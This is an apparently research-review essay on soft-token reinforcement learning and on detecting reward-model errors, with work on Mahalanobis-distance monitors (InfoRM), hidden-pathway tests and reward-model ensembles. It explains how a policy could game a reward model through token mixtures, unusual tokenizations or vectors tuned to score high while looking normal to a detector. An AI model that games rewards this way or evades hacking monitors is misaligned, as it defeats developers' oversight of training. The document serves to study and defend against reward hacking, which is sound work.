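$$\log \pi(\tilde s_t) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \lVert \tilde s_t - s_t \rVert^2 + \text{constant}$$

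The model makes 32 attempts at each problem. If one gets a higher reward than the average of the others, training moves the model's soft tokens towards the noisy vectors used in that attempt and makes the answer that followed more probable.

After reasoning in soft tokens, the model writes its answer in ordinary text. A program gives 100 points for a correct answer, 10 for a wrong one in the right format and 0 otherwise. Apart from the points for format, the score can rise only if accuracy does.

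Soft-token training did about as well as ordinary training when the model had one attempt per problem, and often better when it had 32. With one attempt, a three-billion-parameter Llama model trained on GSM8K solved 77.2% of problems after soft-token training, compared with 75.9% after ordinary training. With 32 attempts, it solved 97.9% of problems at least once, compared with 94.1%.

These figures come from models that reasoned in ordinary tokens during the test. Butt and colleagues found that testing with ordinary tokens generally worked best, even for models trained on soft tokens. Developers can thus train a policy with continuous vectors and still deploy it to write only text.

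Soft-token training on GSM8K also preserved an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on MATH-500. The model solved 44.4% of the problems before training, 44.7% after soft-token training, and only 20.2% after ordinary training.

### Why SofT-GRPO stays close to real tokens

Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SofT-GRPO*, object to adding noise directly to the embedding. The vocabulary has far more tokens than the embedding has dimensions, so many different sets of token weights give the same vector, and there is no way to determine which token probabilities to credit during training. The noise may also move the vector outside the convex hull of the token embeddings, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Because fine-tuning data are limited, Zheng and colleagues want inputs on which the model can still use what it learned in pretraining.

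Their method adds noise to the logarithm of each token's probability. The noise $\epsilon_i$ comes from a Gumbel distribution, which has a useful property: the token with the highest noisy value is an ordinary random sample from the model's probabilities. SofT-GRPO then converts the noisy values to weights:

$$g_i = \log p_i + \epsilon_i, \qquad y_i = \frac{e^{g_i/\tau_g}}{\sum_j e^{g_j/\tau_g}}, \qquad s_t = \sum_i y_i e_i$$

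A lower temperature $\tau_g$ concentrates the weight on one token. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and a temperature of 0.1, one of them gets more than 90% of the weight in about nine out of ten draws. Most soft tokens are therefore close to a real token, but almost none matches one exactly.

For the update, SofT-GRPO calculates how probable the stored values $g_i$ are under the current policy:

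$$\log \pi(g) = \sum_i \Big[-(g_i - \log p_i) - e^{-(g_i - \log p_i)}\Big]$$

It raises this quantity for attempts that score above the group average and lowers it for the others, as GRPO does with token probabilities. One update can therefore adjust several candidate tokens at the same position. The reward again depends only on whether the final text answer is correct.

Across three models, SofT-GRPO's average accuracy with one attempt was only 0.13 percentage points higher than ordinary GRPO's, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts was 2.19 points higher. Replacing its Gumbel noise with Gaussian noise on the probabilities lowered the smallest model's one-attempt accuracy from 61.4% to 53.8%, below the 56.3% it scored without training.

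Training collapsed when Zheng and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.25 or stopped filtering out improbable tokens. They suspect that the soft tokens had left the space of token embeddings. If they mean the convex hull of those embeddings, this can't be the reason, because a soft token is a weighted average of token embeddings and stays inside the hull at any temperature.

A more likely explanation is that the mixtures moved too far from individual tokens. In the example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, both tokens keep at least 10% of the weight in about a quarter of draws at a temperature of 0.25, compared with a tenth at the lower temperature. Nearly all soft tokens are unrealizable at either temperature, so distance from real tokens seems to matter more than realizability. The collapse lowered the reward, so it wasn't reward hacking.

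### When the reward model reads the mixture

None of these policies passes its soft tokens to a reward model, but one could. The reward model would average its own token embeddings, weighted by the policy's probabilities, which requires both models to share a vocabulary. The score's gradient could then pass through the soft tokens into the policy's weights. This is attractive because the gradient shows how to change the probability of every token, while GRPO uses only one number per response.

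*Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* (Yuan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) sends a gradient through soft tokens for another purpose. Its model turns a question into 16 soft tokens and then tries to reconstruct the question from them. The gradient of the reconstruction error updates a small set of temporary weights, and the model then answers the original question in text. With Qwen3-8B, this method solved 73.3% of AIME 2024, compared with 56.7% for the best method that passed on hidden states without a reconstruction check. Training through soft tokens is therefore practical, but this experiment has no reward model whose errors the policy could exploit.

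With a reward model, the danger is that relaxed training, which scores the mixture, has a different goal from training on text. For a single token, the two goals are

$$J_{\text{text}} = \sum_i p_i\, r(e_i), \qquad J_{\text{relaxed}} = r\Big(\sum_i p_i e_i\Big)$$

The probability-weighted average of the tokens' scores equals the score of their weighted average embedding for all probabilities only if the score changes linearly between token embeddings. A linear head doesn't ensure this, because the embeddings pass through many nonlinear layers before they reach it.

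Suppose token A scores 1 and token B scores 0, but the reward model gives their midpoint a score of 3:

| Policy | Relaxed score | Average score of sampled tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 1 |
| A and B equally often | 3 | 0.5 |
| Always B | 0 | 0 |

Relaxed training moves the policy toward the mixture instead of A. When the policy then samples real tokens, it picks A half the time and gets an average reward of 0.5, although always picking A would give 1. The training score is high, and the drop shows up only when someone scores sampled text.

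A common remedy is the straight-through method, which gives the reward model a real sampled token but uses the gradient there as if the policy had submitted a mixture. This makes the scores honest but may leave the training error in place. Let A have the embedding 0 and B the embedding 1, and let the score follow the curve

$$r(e) = 1 + 9e - 10e^2$$

which passes through the three scores above. At A the slope is 9, which favours more B. At B it is −11, which favours more A. If the policy chooses B with probability $p$, the average slope is $9(1-p) - 11p = 9 - 20p$, so training settles at $p = 0.45$. The policy then earns 0.55 instead of 1, even though the reward model has read only real tokens.

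The curve could also dip between A and B. If the midpoint scored −3, relaxed training would avoid mixtures, but a policy that started near B could get stuck there because scores fall on the way to A. Lowering the temperature during training brings soft tokens closer to real ones, which reduces the gap between the two goals but doesn't guarantee that the policy ends up at the better token.

The midpoint example shows that relaxed training can fail, but not how often trained reward models score a mixture above the tokens in it. The free vector that raised Skywork-1.5B's scores doesn't show this either, because that vector could move anywhere in the embedding space, while soft tokens must stay within the convex hull of the token embeddings. A direct test would train a language-model policy through a reward model's gradient and report both the relaxed score and the average score of text sampled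 from the same policy.

### Token sequences that no tokenizer produces

A policy can also produce unrealizable inputs using only real tokens. In the earlier example, it writes "dol" and "phin" where the tokenizer would encode "dolphin" as one token. The user sees the same word either way, but a reward model that receives raw token IDs gets two tokens instead of one.

Two reward models can agree on all text and still disagree about embedding sequences that no text produces, so the argument about text policies does not apply as stated to policies that act in continuous vectors.

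The same text can be split into tokens in many ways. A seven-letter word has 64 possible splits, counting the unsplit word, and a vocabulary that includes every single letter allows at least the split into seven letters. Suppose a reward model scores the standard tokenization of an answer at 2 and a version with one unusual split at 5. Training on raw token IDs would teach the policy to use the unusual split, even though the reader would get exactly the same answer.

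A KL penalty reduces the incentive to do this but may not prevent it. If the reference policy splits the word once in 10,000 times, always splitting it adds about 9.2 nats of divergence. With a penalty strength of 0.1, this subtracts 0.92 points from a gain of 3.

LatentSeek may be especially likely to produce unusual splits, because it chooses the first tokens of an answer independently. Its answers often began with strings such as "thecy" and "theella". If the judge receives these strings as text, the judge's tokenizer may split them into tokens other than the ones LatentSeek chose.

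Decoding the response into text and tokenizing it again before scoring ensures that the reward model receives only embeddings that text can produce. But this complicates methods that reward individual tokens, because the second tokenization can differ from the first. If the policy produced "dol" and "phin" and the text is tokenized again as "dolphin", the reward for "dolphin" has to be divided between the two original tokens.

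## Detecting inputs on which a reward model is unreliable

A reward model that receives only text can still score some of it too highly, so developers want to detect unreliable scores. Researchers have mainly tried measuring how far an input's internal representation lies from those of ordinary responses, and how much the scores from several reward models differ on that input.

### Measuring distance

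Suppose response embeddings had two uncorrelated entries, both with a mean of 0, and that the first had a variance of 4 across ordinary responses and the second a variance of 0.01. By ordinary distance, the point (2, 0) is twice as far from the mean as (0, 1). But a value of 2 is common in the first entry, while a value of 1 in the second is ten standard deviations from normal. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

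$$D_M(s) = \sqrt{(s - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s - \mu)}$$

Here μ is the mean of the ordinary vectors and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. In the example, the formula divides each squared entry by its variance:

$$D_M(2, 0) = \sqrt{4/4} = 1, \qquad D_M(0, 1) = \sqrt{1/0.01} = 10$$

With a linear head, this distance also measures how wrong a score could be. Preference data only weakly constrain the weights in directions where responses hardly vary. Suppose we know from the data only that the errors in the two weights, $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, satisfy $4\Delta_1^2 + 0.01\Delta_2^2 \le 1$. The first weight could then be wrong by up to 0.5 and the second by up to 10, so the score at (2, 0) could be wrong by up to 1 and the score at (0, 1) by up to 10. These bounds equal the two points' distances. The argument holds for any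 vector, whether or not text produces it, as long as the network below the head stays fixed.

### A reward model built for outlier detection

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use Mahalanobis distance to detect reward hacking. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each prompt and response to 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. As in LENS, an encoder turns each text into a small cloud of possible vectors. InfoRM draws a random vector $s$ from that cloud, and a small network $g$ converts it to a score. For a preferred response $w$ and a rejected response $l$, training maximizes

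$$\log \sigma\big(g(s_w) - g(s_l)\big) - \beta \sum_{x \in \{w,\, l\}} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(s \mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

The first term is the usual preference objective. The second penalizes keeping information about the text, so the encoder should drop whatever doesn't help predict preferences. This design is called an information bottleneck. The autoencoder in LENS has a similar penalty, but it must keep enough information to reconstruct the whole embedding. Because InfoRM draws its vectors at random, $g$ also learns from vectors around each text's mean, which almost surely match no text's mean exactly.

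Miao and colleagues trained policies from four base models, each with seven or eight billion parameters. GPT-4 labelled a response as hacked if it was very repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic. On 15 data sets, hacked responses lay far from the starting policy's responses in InfoRM's compressed space, while the trained policy's other responses stayed close to them. Ordinary distance and cosine distance did not separate the two groups clearly.

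The threshold is based on the assumption that the starting policy's vectors follow a normal distribution. With 128 dimensions, a typical response is then about 11.3 from the mean, and only 1% are more than 13.0 away. The share of a policy's responses beyond this threshold is the measure of hacking. In training against an ordinary reward model, this share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. With Llama2-7B, using the share to decide when to stop training gave better policies than a KL penalty did.

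Miao and colleagues also subtract the distance from the reward during training:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x) - \gamma\, D_M(s)\big]$$

With the preferred γ of 0.1, a response at a distance of 11 loses 1.1 points and one at 30 loses 3. Unlike a KL penalty, which lowers the reward for improbable wording, this penalty allows new wording if its compressed representation stays ordinary.

The table compares a Llama2-7B policy trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty with other policies, using GPT-4 as the judge. The remaining comparisons were ties.

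| How the opponent was trained | Helpfulness: wins | Helpfulness: losses | Harmlessness: wins | Harmlessness: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 59.8% | 10.9% | 65.8% | 6.4% |
| Ordinary reward model, KL penalty | 66.3% | 9.6% | 42.8% | 16.1% |
| Average of several reward models | 50.9% | 13.6% | 57.2% | 10.5% |
| InfoRM, KL penalty | 57.0% | 13.0% | 30.0% | 24.2% |
| InfoRM, no penalty | 28.2% | 24.2% | 39.2% | 16.3% |

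The last row shows the effect of the distance penalty alone. In this comparison, wins exceeded losses across the four base models by 3 to 12 percentage points on helpfulness and by 15 to 26 on harmlessness. Without the penalty, InfoRM did not always beat simpler methods. On harmlessness prompts with Qwen2.5-7B, it won 29.7% of comparisons against an ordinary reward model plus a KL penalty and lost 37.8%.

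GPT-4 both labelled the hacked responses and judged the policies, so hacking that GPT-4 missed would not appear in either result. Policies trained with the distance penalty also had few outliers, but this is weak evidence that they hacked less, because the penalty directly reduces the distance. Miao and colleagues justify the penalty with the argument about uncertain weights above, but that argument assumes a linear head, and $g$ is a multi-layer network.

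Outliers indicated reward hacking only in InfoRM's compressed space. In an ordinary reward model's hidden states, many outliers were normal responses. Developers therefore can't just add a distance check to an existing reward model, but they could run InfoRM alongside it as a monitor.

### Vectors that look too normal

All the inputs in these experiments were text, so the study does not show whether InfoRM would flag vectors that no text produces. Distance alone can't identify them. The mean μ has a distance of 0, so it is the most normal point possible by this measure, yet almost certainly no text produces it. A test for unusually small distances would catch μ, since only about 1% of responses should have a distance below 9.7, but the published test flags only large ones. The likelihood filter in LENS likewise checks whether a vector is typical, not whether its label is right.

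A free vector at the token embeddings, like the one Tiwari and colleagues appended to mathematical solutions, would pass through InfoRM's whole encoder and might end up far from ordinary responses. But someone who can follow the gradients of both the score and the distance could search for a vector with a high score and a normal distance. The InfoRM study doesn't test that attack, or the trained gibberish that outscored GPT-5.

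Distance-based detection can also fail because a network never learned the relevant difference. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Mahalanobis distance achieved an AUROC of 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random unfamiliar input a higher alarm value than a random familiar one. Training did not require the classifier to distinguish dogs from cats, so its internal features for the two overlapped.

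Irrelevant features cause the opposite problem, because their variation hides the variation that matters. In larger classifiers, keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by over 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best directions for one kind of image made detection worse for others.

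InfoRM's bottleneck may help because it removes many irrelevant directions, but it could also remove the feature that makes an input strange. For example, if no preference pair depends on whether a citation is real, training does little to make the encoder preserve that information, and a response with invented sources could look normal.

### The same distance, a different computation

To learn what a hidden state encodes, researchers often change part of it and see how the output changes. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that such interventions often create states unlike any that occur naturally. For instance, if natural states fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Three common methods also moved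 the hidden states of real networks away from their natural distribution.

Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if it has no effect on later layers. In the first example, moving an embedding along (1, −2, 0) does not change the score from the reward head with weights (1, 0.5, 0.75), because 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. Adding (100, −200, 0) to a response embedding would therefore trigger any distance-based alarm but leave the score unchanged.

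A departure is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention. In one of their examples, a small network adds up three units and assigns a state to class A if the total is positive, and to class B otherwise. The third unit computes

$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The natural states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) in class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) in class B. The third unit's activation is zero for all four. Adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), moves both class B states into class A. For (0, 0, 1, 1), the change activates the first unit, which is also active for a natural class A state. For (0, 0, 1, 0), the whole output after the change comes from the third unit. Both altered states are 0.87 from the nearest natural state, so that distance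 can't show which one used the third unit.

Grant and colleagues stress that whether a departure from natural states is harmful depends on the claim a researcher wants to support. They trained interventions to stay closer to those states, but caution that a smaller departure doesn't rule out hidden pathways. They leave open how to tell whether such pathways are present.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built a test with known answers by adding hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to seven billion parameters. The added units stayed at zero on every test prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed the network outside its normal range. Liu and Chen then switched the units off to identify which interventions had depended on them.

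In a small artificial network, they set each detector to catch 90% of pernicious cases. At that setting, three distance measures also flagged 93% to 100% of harmless ones. Liu and Chen therefore propose looking at later layers instead of the place where the intervention occurs. Their measure, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), repeats the calculation while holding each later neuron within the range it takes in natural runs with the same answer. It then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears:

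$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \text{sign}(L)\,(L - L_{\text{held}})\big)}{\text{median natural } |L|}$$

Here $L$ is the gap between the network's raw scores for the two possible answers. If the gap is 4 after the intervention, is 1 with the neurons held in range, and is typically 3 in natural runs, then HPC is 1. If the departure has no effect on later layers, HPC is 0. In the small network, HPC flagged none of the harmless cases.

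The table shows each method's AUROC for identifying interventions that relied on a planted pathway. It covers two of the language models on a task about choosing "he" or "she", and includes only interventions that produced the intended answer. The pathway either drove one existing neuron beyond its range or was spread over 128 neurons that each stayed within their own range.

| Detector | Pythia-1.4B: one neuron | Pythia-1.4B: 128 in range | Qwen2.5-7B: one neuron | Qwen2.5-7B: 128 in range |
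|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural states | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| HPC | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| HPC with projection | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

Values below 0.5 mean that misleading interventions tended to look more normal than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that small, typical-looking changes could activate the planted pathways, while genuine successes often needed larger changes. HPC worked well when single neurons left their normal range, but was much less reliable when only the combination of values was unnatural. First projecting the activity onto similar natural activity helped on some models, but no method reliably solved the Qwen case in the table.

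Optimization made hidden pathways a larger problem. On the same task, when the pathways pushed single neurons out of range or added new neurons, 81% to 100% of a trained intervention's successes relied on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%. In the models without planted pathways, standard interventions almost never depended on neurons outside their range, though HPC would have missed combinations of normal values there too.

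These experiments used language models choosing between two answers, so they don't show how common hidden pathways are in reward models. HPC would have to be adapted for reward models, for example by comparing a response with others that have similar scores. It could then be used to test whether the high score that Skywork-1.5B wrongly gave the free vector depends on activity that ordinary solutions never cause, although unusual activity doesn't prove that a score is wrong.

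### Disagreement among reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random starting weights of the head and the order of the examples. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose four reward models give a response 2 points and a fifth gives it 7. The mean is 3 and the lowest score is 2. The variance is 4, so subtracting half of it from the mean gives 1. Taking the lowest score or subtracting for variance therefore limits the effect of one faulty model. But if all five models wrongly give the response 7 points, all three methods return 7.

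Coste and colleagues also flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. They sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt and used a larger reward model as the gold standard. With the flipped labels, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model. Optimizing the mean still led to some reward hacking, while the two cautious rules led to none. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced hacking, but preventing it also required a KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, preventing it required a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

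Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that scores alone can't reveal an error that all the models share, which limits disagreement as a detector. If four models each give a response 5 points, its quality may be 5, or its quality may be 2 and every score 3 points too high. Both cases produce the same scores, and so the same disagreement.

Correlated errors also reduce the value of extra models. If $J$ models have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces error only as much as averaging

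$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J - 1)\rho}$$

independent models would. In one test with four models, Afrin and Shihab estimated this number at about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56. The true number may be higher, because they measured errors against another learned model. As they show, noise in that model looks exactly like an error that the whole ensemble shares.

In a further test, five reward models scored 32 solutions to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing the solution with the highest mean score gave a correct solution for 10.0% of the problems. Penalizing disagreement among the models raised this to 10.8%, a difference well within the uncertainty. The policy that wrote the solutions was very weak, so the test could have missed a moderate benefit.

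Shared errors matter more as optimization continues. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if reward models share a bias, adding more of them leads to the policy that scores best on their biased average. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained against several evaluators improved at first, but then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. It had learned patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators approved even when the solutions were wrong.

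Disagreement could be more useful for vectors that no text produces. Suppose two linear heads are trained on response embeddings whose second entry is always 0. Training leaves their second weights near their random starting values, so the heads might have weights of (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.4). Both score the ordinary point (2, 0) at 2, but they score (2, 10) at 5 and −2. This disagreement correctly signals that the training data didn't determine the scores. But if both second weights had started at zero, the heads would agree on (2, 10) with just as little evidence.

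Scoring free vectors also limits which models can serve in the ensemble. Any reward model can score text, so developers can combine models from different families that make different mistakes. A free vector has meaning only in one model's embedding space, and a model from another family may not accept a vector of that length. The ensemble would therefore consist mostly of models trained from the same base, which are more likely to share errors.

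### False alarms and missed errors

Each of these detectors can reject good text because it is new. A correct proof that uses an unusual method may lie far from the starting policy's answers, activate rarely used neurons and make the reward models in an ensemble disagree. If training penalizes any of these, the policy learns to avoid such proofs.

The share of alarms that are false is highest when hacking is still rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of hacked responses and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 100 of 10,000 responses are hacked, it flags 90 of them along with 99 normal ones, so more than half of the alarms are false. If half the responses are hacked, it flags 4,500 of them and only 50 normal ones. Individual alarms are therefore least trustworthy early in training, when a developer could still prevent most of the damage.

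A detector can also make the opposite error and pass an input that lies close to real data but has the wrong score, such as an otherwise normal answer that names Zuma instead of Ramaphosa. Reward models trained on the same comparisons may all give that answer the wrong score. A stricter distance threshold would reject the correct answer almost as often as the wrong one, so catching this error requires checking the fact itself.
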